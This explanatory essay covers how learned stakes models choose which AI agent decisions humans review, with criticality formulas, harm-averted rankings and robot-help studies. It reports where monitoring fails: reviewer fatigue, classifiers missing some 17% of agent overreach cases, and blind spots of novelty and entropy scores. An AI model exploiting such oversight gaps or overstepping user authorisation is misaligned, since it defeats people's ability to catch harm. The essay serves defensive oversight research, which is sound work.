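# Directing oversight to high-stakes decisions when the estimate of the stakes is itself learned

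## Rare harmful decisions and limited review

Human oversight of an automated system means that people check its decisions and correct its mistakes. Many systems now make far more decisions than people can check, and a growing number of schemes use a second model to choose which ones people review. The *stakes* of a decision are the harm or benefit that depends on making it well. A *stakes model* is a learned function that scores decisions by their stakes. The *review budget* is the amount of checking available, counted in decisions or reviewer hours.

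Suppose an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) makes ten million decisions a week, and people can check ten thousand of them, or one in a thousand. Nearly all the decisions are harmless whatever the agent chooses, but five each week could do serious damage, such as wiping a customer database or sending confidential records to a stranger. If the reviewers pick their ten thousand at random, the chance that they see even one of the five in a given week is about half a percent. On average they will wait two hundred weeks to see the first, and by then the agent will have made about a thousand such decisions.

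With a good stakes model, the same reviewers could look at the ten thousand highest-scored decisions and see all five every week, but with a bad one they might never see any. A consequential decision that the model scores as unimportant is a *false negative*, and reviewers who look only at high-scored decisions will not see it.

These figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible. The AI developer Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) made by its customers' agents. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified 0.8% of them as apparently irreversible, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Most irreversible actions do no harm (Anthropic's example is an email to a customer), so the dangerous share is presumably much smaller. Still, 0.8% of ten million is 80,000, so checking every irreversible action would take eight times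 the review budget.

### States, actions and values

Much of the research on this problem uses the language of reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A *state* is the situation the agent faces, an *action* is something it can do in that state, and a *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, a number rating the immediate result, and moves to a new state. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

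A reward covers only the immediate step, while the damage from a bad decision often arrives later. The *value function* V(s) therefore gives the expected total of future rewards from state s if the agent keeps following its policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The *Q-function* Q(s, a) gives this total when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Deleting a folder and archiving it may earn the same immediate reward, since both free up disk space. If the folder held the only copy of something, their Q-values differ widely. That difference is one possible measure of stakes.

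### Approval, review and labels

People can spend the budget on approving actions before they happen, on reviewing them afterwards, or on labelling them as training data.

Approval is the only one of these that stops a harmful action outright, but it makes the system wait. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, a researcher watched an agent play the video game Pong and blocked its forbidden moves, taking 0.8 seconds on average per observation. At that pace, ten million decisions would occupy about 55 full-time reviewers for a week, and database commands take longer to judge than frames of Pong.

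Reviewers also become less attentive as they review more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, secretly replacing one request in each coding session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose, so people guarding their own work may well do better than 13.6%. These limitations are less likely to explain the decline with repetition, which suggests that asking people to approve more actions can reduce the scrutiny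 each one gets.

Reviewing decisions afterwards doesn't delay the system. It can reveal patterns and help undo some harm, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. It also usually requires selecting which cases to review. For example, when Anthropic graded past coding sessions for the severity of any harm, it drew them from sessions that a safety pipeline had already flagged. Many users choose an approach between prior approval and later review, watching the agent and stepping in. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

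Unlike an approval, a label can affect decisions that the labeller never sees. In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, a human blocked catastrophic moves for four and a half hours while the researchers recorded every state and action and whether the human had intervened. They then trained a classifier on these records, and it took over the blocking. Each human judgement therefore served as both an approval decision and a label. These two uses can favour reviewing different decisions, because the one that would do the most harm today may teach the classifier little that is new.

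### When retraining is enough

Some systems don't need this selection, because people can let errors happen and then correct them by retraining. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, defines a setting as *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When conditions change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases corrects it before the errors add up to anything serious.

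The formal version has three quantities. Let U[t](y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and behaves as it should from then on. Then ρ is the largest difference in U that one decision can make, k is the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining on new data takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. The target is a total utility within

O(ρk√T)

of what a well-behaved ("aligned") system would achieve, where O(·) leaves out constant factors. Because of the square root, four times as many decisions bring only twice the total shortfall, and the average shortfall per decision halves.

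The supporting argument counts the damage one decision at a time. The loss at step t is U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]), where y[t] is the system's actual output and y*[t] is the output an aligned system would have given. Since U assumes good behaviour from the next step on, the utility after the actual output at step t equals the utility of the aligned output at step t + 1. The intermediate terms therefore cancel when the losses are added, leaving exactly the total shortfall. Known results for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, show that this sum stays within the target when the problem is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley for training to descend into. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, and Christiano has no proof for that case, but he expects a similar bound on heuristic grounds.

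The argument also depends on training rewarding the right thing. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) allows for a trained system that still errs in a fraction ε′ of cases, which adds a second term, ρε′T, to its bound. That term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so retraining on the same flawed signal does not shrink it.

Even with a perfect training signal, the bound is useful only when ρk, the total damage the system can do before retraining, is small relative to everything at stake. If the agent's owners retrain it every night, k is about 1.4 million decisions. If no decision can cost more than a cent, ρk is about $14,000, which a large firm can absorb. If one decision can destroy a database worth $50 million, ρ is $50 million, and the bound allows losses greater than the value of everything the firm owns. The first such error destroys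 the database, and retraining can only improve the decisions that follow.

One option is to change the agent's environment so that no single decision can do much harm. Buhl and colleagues sketch a research agent that runs in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, after which its developers reset everything. The developers would then have to show that serious sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions, and that an agent with a known error rate is very unlikely to reach that number before the reset. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that this argument fails if one bad action is enough. One bad action can be enough when an agent sends emails and edits live databases, so its overseers need to find the dangerous decisions before or as they happen.

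### The cost of random testing

Random testing beforehand can show that dangerous errors are too rare to worry about, but only with a very large number of trials. If a system fails with probability ε on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−εn). That chance is still about 37% after 1/ε trials, and a tester needs about 3/ε trials to bring it down to 5%. For the agent with five dangerous decisions in ten million, 1/ε is two million reviews, which at ten thousand a week would take the two hundred weeks of the opening example.

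*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it fails less than once in 100 million miles (ε = 10⁻⁸ per mile). To be reasonably confident of that, the company must test-drive at least 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, it needs about 300 million miles without an accident. A substantial change to the software arguably restarts the count.

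Measuring the average loss directly takes no fewer samples. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual guarantee for test averages, requires a²·ln(1/δ)/(2η²) samples to bring the estimate within η of the truth with probability 1 − δ, where a is the largest possible loss. The requirement grows with the square of a, so a crash 10⁸ times as bad as an ordinary trip is good multiplies it by 10¹⁶.

Simulation makes each trial easier to run but doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using under 300,000 practice episodes for each. The median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. Evaluation could therefore take more episodes than training. When the researchers used random testing to choose among 50 versions of an agent, 36 never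 failed, so the test gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Importance sampling can reduce the number of episodes needed by drawing more cases from where failures are likely and correcting for the oversampling, but it requires some idea of where failures are likely.

### Fixed rules and learned scores

The simplest source of that idea is a written rule. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, sort uses of AI by their potential impact and assign a form of oversight to each level of risk. For low-risk systems, a person monitors and steps in when something looks wrong. At higher levels, a person confirms or corrects outputs as they come, or keeps final authority over the whole operation. The European Union's AI Act also starts from categories. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and will take full effect in 2028, as described in *AI Act* (2025),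 the European Parliament's guide to the law's timetable. Anyone can read and dispute such a rule, and it applies before the system has made any mistakes.

However, these categories apply to whole systems, so all ten million of one agent's decisions would fall into the same class. Rules can also sort individual actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fixed list that lets through tools that cannot change anything, and another rule that lets through edits inside the user's project, which version control can reverse. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that judges each action against written criteria before the action runs.

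Rules stop working well at that point because the form of an action is a poor guide to its consequences. A rule that permits Python scripts permits anything a script can do. Sending code to a repository is routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public. Saunders and colleagues argue more generally that hand-written checks don't scale to domains where accidents are diverse. A rule broad enough to cover every danger, like the one about irreversible actions, also flags more decisions than reviewers can handle. A learned score can rank decisions, so reviewers can start at the top and stop when the budget runs out. Rules can still set a minimum for the score. For example, Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company.

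### Too few failures to learn from

A learned score needs examples, and examples of the decisions that matter most are scarce. Saunders and colleagues calculated the human time needed to train a classifier by multiplying the time per label, the number of observations for each catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the classifier has to see. In Pong, where they made the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone, this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. There were only 166 observations for each catastrophe because the untrained agent often entered the zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, that number rose to around 100,000, and labeling enough observations to find 120 catastrophes would have taken 110 days.

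For the agent that makes five dangerous decisions a week, random review finds one example every two hundred weeks, so collecting 120 would take about 460 years. A good stakes model would find them far sooner, but it needs these examples for training. Uesato and colleagues had the same problem with their humanoid, because fitting a predictor of its falls in the ordinary way would have taken many more episodes than training the humanoid itself.

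Developers can get around this circularity by borrowing examples from weaker systems that fail more often, or by starting from a language model that has already learned a good deal about how software goes wrong. Both approaches assume that the borrowed failures resemble the real ones, and developers need real failures to check that. Anthropic had 52 real cases of its coding agent overstepping what a user had authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, about nine, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The company collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The test therefore left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the 17% miss rate applies only to the kinds of danger that people had already learned to recognise.

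## What a stakes score should measure

Guidance on human oversight often lists several different quantities together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents across organisations, leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and sends people those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. A person can apply such a list with common sense, but a stakes model has to turn it into one number, and actions often score high on some items and low on others. A bank transfer that an agent makes every morning has a high impact but isn't novel. Reading a lunch menu in an unfamiliar file format is novel and may lower the agent's confidence, but nobody needs to check it.

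Five quantities commonly go by the name of stakes or risk:

- *Severity* is how bad the outcome would be if things went wrong.
- *Probability of error* is the chance that the system decides wrongly.
- *Criticality* is how much the expected outcome depends on which action the system takes.
- *Novelty* is how little the situation resembles the system's training data.
- *Harm averted per unit of review* is the expected loss that a check prevents, divided by the cost of the check.

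A review budget should maximize the last of these quantities. That quantity is the hardest to estimate, so most stakes models use one of the others instead. Criticality has the most developed mathematics and comes in several versions.

### Formulas for criticality

All of them start from the Q-function, Q(s, a). The simplest is the gap between the best action and the worst:

max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

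Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, use this gap as a quick estimate, because a trained agent can compute it in real time. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one. They wanted to show people the moments that matter most in a robot's behaviour, and they defined a state as critical if acting at random there would turn out much worse than acting well:

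max_a Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s, a) > t

Here |A| is the number of possible actions and t is a threshold. The difference is small on an empty highway, where a car can speed up or drift slightly without consequence, and large when the car in front brakes hard.

A third version starts from uncertainty about the outcome. Let R be the return, the total discounted reward from this state onwards. Before the agent acts, R has some variance, and choosing an action usually removes part of it. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, define a state's importance as the average reduction:

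SI(s) = Var(R | s) − E_a[Var(R | s, a)]

The law of total variance splits the first term into the average variance that remains after each action plus the variance between the actions' expected returns. The remaining variance cancels, which leaves

SI(s) = Var_a[Q(s, a)]

with every action equally likely. So the reduction in the variance of the return is simply the variance of the Q-values.

Grushin and colleagues wanted a standard against which to check such formulas, and they call theirs *true criticality*. It is the expected drop in reward if the agent acts at random for n steps, starting at time t, and then goes back to its policy π:

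c(t, n; π) = E_π[R] − E_π′[R]

where π′ is the policy with those n random actions. For n = 1, the second term is the average Q-value, so true criticality equals best minus average whenever the agent's own choice is the best action. A larger n also picks up states where the agent could recover from one slip but not from several in a row.

These measures can rank states differently even when the Q-values are known exactly. Grushin and colleagues compare two states with 21 actions each. In the first, the agent's action earns 100 and the other twenty earn −100. In the second, the actions earn from −100 to 100 in steps of 10. Ignoring the agent's choice does more damage in the first state, but the variance is higher in the second. The table adds a state where one action is disastrous and a state where every action is.

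| Rewards of the 21 actions | Best − worst | Best − average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| one at 100, twenty at −100 | 200 | 190.5 | 1,814 |
| −100 to 100 in steps of 10 | 200 | 100 | 3,667 |
| twenty at 100, one at −100 | 200 | 9.5 | 1,814 |
| all at −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Variance gives the same score to a state where only one action is safe and a state where only one action is fatal. Best minus worst gives the first three rows the same score. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, discuss an example like the third row, a car on a straight road with no traffic. Almost anything the driver does is fine, but a sudden turn of the wheel puts the car into a wall. They suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it, which makes the road not critical for a driver who never swerves.

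A software agent with a command line can almost always delete everything it has access to. The gap in value between its best and worst actions is therefore close to its maximum in nearly every state, which makes the gap useless for ranking states by stakes.

The formulas also require different information. The first three need Q-values for actions that the agent rarely takes, and a learned Q-function has the least data on those actions. The average and the variance also need a list of actions to average over. Pong has only a handful of moves, but a language model can write an unlimited number of commands, most of them gibberish, so an average over them means very little.

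Measuring true criticality requires a simulator that can return to the same moment repeatedly, but not a learned Q-function. Grushin and colleagues replayed each moment at least ten times for each value of n and followed the game for 459 further steps, beyond which rewards have only about 1% of their original weight at the discount factor of 0.99. Collecting the data for two Atari games, with two agents each, took about a week on one desktop computer. That is too slow for live oversight, so they used the simulations to calibrate the quick gap and expressed the result as a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can probably tolerate.

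### Confidence as a substitute

Some researchers avoid Q-values and measure how strongly the agent prefers one action, usually by the entropy of the policy. Entropy is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Huang and colleagues offer low entropy as a second definition of a critical state, and *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) uses negative entropy as its measure of "state importance".

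By contrast, *CARL* (2025), which presents a training method for language-model agents, reports that high-criticality states have clearly higher entropy, because several actions look plausible there. *DiVeR* (2026) likewise treats disagreement among a robot policy's candidate actions as a sign of criticality, and finds that this disagreement correlates with criticality measured by running the candidates.

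Both can be right about their own agents. Huang and colleagues trained theirs with a method that rewards the agent for acting randomly wherever that does little harm to its performance, so a firm preference suggests that the action matters. Without that incentive, a firm preference may only mean that the agent finds the choice easy. An agent that is confidently about to wipe the wrong server has low entropy, so one approach would send it for review first and the other would send it last. Entropy is better understood as a clue to the probability of error, and anyone who builds a stakes model on it has to check whether low entropy indicates high or low stakes for that agent.

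### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers finds the main database corrupted and no usable backup. The data are lost whatever it does next. The outcome is severe, so a severity score would send reviewers to this case first, though they could do little except confirm the loss. The Q-values are all equally low, so every gap formula gives zero. That is the right score when a reviewer can only choose among the agent's options. Karino and colleagues give an example with a good outcome from the game Breakout. In one frame, the paddle is already in place and will hit the ball whatever the agent does, so their measure does not count the frame as critical.

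That zero depends on the list of actions, though. A reviewer may be able to do things the agent can't, such as phoning a supplier who still has an old copy. The value of review is then how much better the reviewer's best action is than the agent's, and the formulas leave this out unless somebody adds the reviewer's options to the list.

The decision that mattered came six weeks earlier, when the agent cut backup retention from thirty days to one. This freed some disk space and caused no harm that day. A correct Q-function would show a gap in value between changing the setting and leaving it alone, but discounting can shrink that gap to almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss a thousand steps away counts for about 0.004% of its size, so losing a $50 million database would count for roughly $2,200. A simulation that stopped after 459 steps wouldn't reach the loss. Grushin and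 colleagues defend discounting on the grounds that the agent itself learned to maximise discounted reward. This is fair when the aim is to judge how well the agent plays. But the company bears the whole loss, so a stakes score should count harm in full, or discount it slowly enough that even the last consequences still count.

It is hard to assign credit to early steps, even over short distances. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which an agent walks nine steps to a key, picks it up, walks nine steps to a door and opens it. Both methods compared in the paper identified picking up the key as critical. Only one also identified some of the earlier steps, although the true scores peak where an expert decides to head for the key. Assigning credit to a backup setting that matters six weeks later is much harder.

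A novelty score underrates bottlenecks that the agent knows well. In a maze that Karino and colleagues built, every successful route passes through a single gap in a column of cliffs. Once the agent had learned the route, a novelty score would rank the gap near the bottom, even though the gap has the highest importance score in the maze because two of the four possible moves there lead off a cliff.

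The variance of Q works in that maze, but a robot arm has a continuum of movements. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, plotted several scores along a demonstration in which an arm picks up a hammer and drives in a nail. The moment that tolerates least error comes just before the grasp, when the gripper has to line up with the handle. Variance and best minus average both peaked elsewhere, while the arm was in contact with objects. They take in every movement the arm could make, including wild ones that the policy would never produce. Ciftci and colleagues instead measure the worst that a small slip can do. Written so that higher Q-values are better, their score is

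C(s) = Q(s, a) − min_{|δ| ≤ ε} Q(s, a + δ)

where a is the expert's action, δ is a slip, and ε is the largest slip allowed. To estimate it, they train an adversary that nudges the robot towards failure, which took 50 practice runs for one real robot task and 150 for another.

They tested the scores by giving high-scoring states more weight in training. Average success over four simulated tasks was 61.5% with their own score, 49.2% with variance, 46.0% with best minus average, and 48.5% with no weighting. This is indirect evidence about how well the scores rank decisions for review, and their weighting made no real difference on one of the tasks, inserting a peg. Still, the results suggest that the size of the slip matters. For a software agent, somebody would have to decide what counts as a small slip, because typing "prod" instead of "test" changes only a few characters but could run a command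 on the live system.

Now suppose that the server agent copies the database to a test machine every night, with a command that would wipe the live system if it named the wrong machine. It has done this a thousand times without a mistake. The gap between the best and worst actions is enormous, but a reviewer who checks an agent that never errs averts nothing. *Critical-State RL* (2026), on training agents to use tools, has a quantity for this, *headroom*, which is the best Q-value minus the average that the policy itself achieves:

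max_a Q(s, a) − E_{a∼π}[Q(s, a)]

Headroom is zero where the agent always takes the best action, however bad the alternatives are, and high where it makes a serious mistake.

True criticality, by contrast, is low when the agent's own action is the mistake, as Grushin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two actions are worth 100 and −100, and the agent takes the bad one. Headroom is 200, but one-step true criticality is −100, because a random choice would do better on average. Grushin and colleagues expect the quick gap to stay high in such situations, because the agent will have learned from similar ones in which it acted well. Headroom is the better target for deciding what to review, because a review helps by changing what the agent does.

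Headroom is hard to estimate. An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value has zero headroom according to its own Q-function, even when it is about to do something terrible, so the estimate has to come from somewhere else. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Treated as random tests, a thousand faultless copies are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.3%. With a $50 million database at risk, an error rate of 0.3% would mean an expected loss of $150,000 a night, which would justify a good deal of checking.

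### Ranking by harm averted

Headroom mixes the chance of an error with its cost, and estimating them separately is usually easier. Let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, and L the loss compared with the right decision. If nobody reviews it, the expected loss is pL. Let d be the chance that a review finds and fixes an error if there is one. The error then survives with probability p(1 − d), and the expected loss falls to p(1 − d)L. The review has averted pLd. If it costs c units of reviewer time, the harm averted per unit is

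pLd / c

and reviewers should start with the decisions for which this is highest.

An agent might face three decisions. A is a customer refund, which the agent often gets slightly wrong and a reviewer can easily check. B is a database migration, which rarely fails but is ruinous when it does. A reviewer needs twice as long to check B as A, and catches half the errors. C is a change to an obscure security setting, and reviewers almost never spot errors in it.

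| Decision | p | L | d | c | pL | pLd/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 50 | 1.0 |

Ranking by probability of error gives A, C, B. Ranking by loss gives B, C, A. Ranking by expected loss, pL, which is what many people mean by risk, gives C, B, A. Ranking by harm averted per unit of review gives B, A, C. With two units of time, reviewers who use the last ranking check B and avert 5 units of harm. Reviewers who rank by expected loss check C first, do not have enough time left for B, and check A instead, averting a total of 2.8 units.

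If reviewers could divide their time as finely as they liked, with proportional benefit, this rule would be optimal, because moving a minute from a lower-ranked decision to a higher-ranked one would always help. Real reviews are mostly all or nothing, so choosing among them is a knapsack problem, which means finding the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space, and the ranking is only an approximation. Suppose a fourth decision, D, offers 3 units of averted harm for one unit of time. Reviewing D first leaves too little time for B, so reviewers do D and A, which together avert 4.8 units of harm, when B alone would have averted 5. The shortfall can't exceed the value of the first review that didn't fit, so it hardly matters in a queue of thousands of short reviews.

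A bigger problem is that the rule treats d as fixed. Anthropic's testers became less likely to catch a dangerous command as the requests piled up, so each decision added to the queue can lower d for the others. The rule also leaves out any damage done by review. If a reviewer wrongly blocks a correct decision with probability f, causing a loss M, the expected gain falls by (1 − p)fM. For B, a 1% chance of a wrong block that loses 500 units would cancel nearly all of the 5 units that the review averts. Wrong blocks are a particular risk when errors are very rare, because nearly every decision reviewed is then correct.

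The formula has no separate term for novelty. Novelty matters because p tends to be higher in unfamiliar situations and all the estimates are less reliable there. The rule is meant for preventing harm, so an overseer who wants to estimate how often the system fails needs a different one.

### What a review can change

Of the four inputs, d is the easiest to overlook. A reviewer may well know things that the system doesn't, and this can be a poor guide to whether the review will help. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, work out what separates the two. A system holds a belief b about the world, such as a probability that a patient is ill, and takes the action a with the highest expected reward, V(b). After hearing from a human, it holds a new belief b′. Write r_a(b′) for the expected reward of sticking with the old action under the new belief. The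 *boundary regret* is

V(b′) − r_a(b′)

and it is zero unless the human's opinion makes another action better. Shah and colleagues proved that the value of consulting the human is exactly the average boundary regret over the opinions the human might give. The value of consulting is the average of V(b′) minus V(b). Updated beliefs average out to the original belief, so sticking with the old action has an expected reward of V(b) whether or not anyone consults the human. Subtracting that action's reward inside the average therefore gives the same total.

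For example, suppose that treating an ill patient is worth 5, not treating a healthy one is worth 1, and errors are worth nothing. Treating is then best whenever the chance of illness is above one in six. A radiologist who lowers the estimate from 60% to 30% gives the system a lot of information but doesn't change its decision to treat. One who lowers it from 20% to 10% does change the decision. Not treating now has an expected value of 0.9 and treating has one of 0.5, so the boundary regret is 0.4.

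Shah and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays, with five radiologists and five conditions. For each radiologist, they took the majority view of the other four as the truth. Among the tenth of cases in which the model and the radiologist disagreed most, 11.2% had zero boundary regret when both kinds of correct decision were worth the same. That share rose to 97.4% when a correct negative was worth five times as much as a correct positive, which set the threshold for treatment at five in six. The radiologists and their knowledge were the same under both sets of values.

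They then let each policy choose 5% of the cases for review. With equal rewards, ranking by expected boundary regret raised the average reward per case by 0.046. Ranking by closeness to the decision threshold raised it by 0.040, and ranking by how much the radiologist was likely to add to the prediction raised it by 0.021, only slightly more than the 0.018 from choosing at random. These gains assume that the system correctly combines the radiologist's answer with its own belief and acts on the result, which may not happen in a busy hospital. It is encouraging that the threshold rule did so well, since it needs no model of the human. When correct positives were worth five times as much, it came within 5% of the best policy.

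Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, reach a related conclusion about which parts of a single decision to check. In a linear model, the value of a human opinion on one factor is the square of that factor's effect on the outcome, multiplied by the variation in human opinion that the AI's assessment doesn't explain. If the AI is always two points too generous, no variation is left unexplained, because subtracting two from its score gives the human one. They tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, each judged on ten aspects. Human judgements on three well-chosen aspects predicted reviewers' scores almost as well as judgements on all ten, while choosing aspects by importance alone or by disagreement alone did substantially worse. A language model inferred the human judgements from existing reviews, so the predictions are probably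 better than they would be with fresh reviewers.

### Review value on planted errors

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a complete score of this kind in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. Their score, which corresponds to pLd/c, multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by its impact and by how readily someone could repair it, then divides by the cost of review. Their benchmark has 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half are correct, and half contain planted errors of five kinds, such as a changed number or a *scope distortion*, which overstates how widely a finding applies.

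The budget covers 144 answers, or 20% of the total. Since 360 answers are wrong, even a perfect ranking leaves 60% of the wrong ones unreviewed. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% unreviewed and ranking by review value left 60.0%, so the two are practically equal on this measure and neither could do much better. Park and colleagues then counted an error as gone only if a reviewer had received it and the benchmark's data determined the correction. On this measure, 88.1% of wrong answers remained uncorrected with the risk ranking and 71.6% with the review-value ranking. With 144 reviews each, the risk ranking fixed about 43 errors and the review-value ranking fixed about 102.

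No people took part, and the repairs followed fixed rules. Park and colleagues also set the impact and repair values themselves, by type of error. A changed number has an impact of 1 and a repair value of 1, so its product is 1. A scope distortion has an impact of 2 but a repair value of only 0.09, so its product is 0.18. An answer with a 20% risk of containing a changed number therefore ranks above an answer that is certain to contain a scope distortion. Review reached 56 of the 60 changed numbers and none of the 60 scope distortions.

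The better-scoring rule did worse on severity, as measured by Park and colleagues' impact values. The share of impact-weighted error left unreviewed rose from 0.549 to 0.668 because reviewers spent their time on errors that were easy to fix and less serious. That is a sensible use of reviewers if scope distortions are almost impossible to repair, but less so if a person could simply delete the overstated sentence. The benchmark gives no credit for repairing a scope distortion, so it cannot show which is true, though Park and colleagues say that people may well be able to fix such errors in practice.

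The advantage also depends on the assumed values. It held under 84.3% of random changes of up to 0.3 in the numbers behind the repair values, but raising all of them by 0.2 erased it, leaving 0.888 exposed against 0.881 for risk alone. C's rank in the earlier example is just as sensitive. C has the largest expected loss of the three but comes last because d is 0.02. If d were above 0.05, C would come first. A developer who relies on such a score would need to measure how often reviewers fix each kind of error, including the kinds that the score keeps out of the queue.

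## Learned scores that decide when a person looks

Few working systems estimate how much harm a review would prevent. Most learn something simpler, such as the chance that a robot will fail or the apparent seriousness of a conversation, and send the highest-scoring cases to people. Researchers have published enough about some of these scores to count the cases that would reach a person and those that would not.

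### Robots that request help

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a supervisor demonstrates a task by remote control and a robot learns to imitate the movements. The robot then attempts the task itself, hands control back when it needs help, and learns from the supervisor's corrections. In an earlier method, HG-DAgger, the supervisor watches the whole time and decides when to step in, which is impractical for one person with several robots. ThriftyDAgger instead uses two learned scores, risk and novelty, to determine when the supervisor should step in.

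The risk score comes from a Q-function whose only reward is for reaching the goal. Q(s, a) estimates the discounted probability that the robot will finish the task if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy π. Risk is the remainder:

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

The researchers train the Q-function on recorded steps from a state s to the next state s′. The target value is 1 if s is already a goal state and γQ(s′, π(s′)) otherwise, so credit for success spreads backwards from the goal. Hoque and colleagues note that this Q-function only has to separate risky states from the rest, which takes less accuracy than controlling the robot. Discounting also makes the estimated risk higher when the robot is further from the goal. With γ at 0.99, a robot that is certain to finish in 100 steps has a Q-value of 0.37 and so a risk of 0.63.

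For novelty, the researchers train several copies of the policy, each on a different random resample of the supervisor's data. The copies propose similar movements in familiar states and tend to diverge in unfamiliar ones, so the variance of their proposals serves as the novelty score. The robot hands over control if

Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s, π(s)) > β

This rule uses the risk score only in familiar states, because a novel state triggers a handover whatever its risk. Hoque and colleagues chose this design because they trust the Q-function only near the states on which they trained it. Far from those states it could return any number, including a misleadingly low one. Novelty alone would miss familiar bottlenecks, such as fitting a ring over a peg. The design relies on the novelty score to recognise unfamiliar states, but copies of the policy trained on overlapping data can agree on the same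 wrong movement in an unfamiliar state. The robot would then depend on a risk estimate with little training data to support it.

The supervisor sets a budget α, the share of time steps in which the robot should request help, and this determines δ and β. With a budget of 1%, β is the risk level that only 1% of the robot's past states exceeded, and δ is the corresponding level of novelty. This saves a lot of tuning, but it fixes the amount of help and leaves the acceptable level of risk undefined. A nearly perfect robot would still request help in its riskiest 1% of states, and a poor one would start with the same budget. The full budget also applies to each threshold separately. In the main experiment, novelty triggered handovers in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, so the total was nearly twice the target.

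In that experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The comparison methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, trigger a request for help when they predict that the robot's movement would differ a lot from the supervisor's.

| Method | Human actions per training episode | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | none | 24/100 | not tested |
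| SafeDAgger | 19.8 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 13.2 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger (person decides) | 20.3 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 35.1 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 7.8 | 49/100 | 18/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 43.6 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

ThriftyDAgger's robot received about twice as much human control as HG-DAgger's, which could explain some of its lead but probably not all of it, because the version without novelty received nearly as much human control and did no better than LazyDAgger. With human help, ThriftyDAgger's robot succeeded in all twenty trials, which is encouraging but still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

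Hoque and colleagues also tested their method on a surgical robot that used camera images to route a cable around four pegs. On its own, the robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts with their method, 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger, and none with imitation only. With human help, it succeeded every time with both interactive methods.

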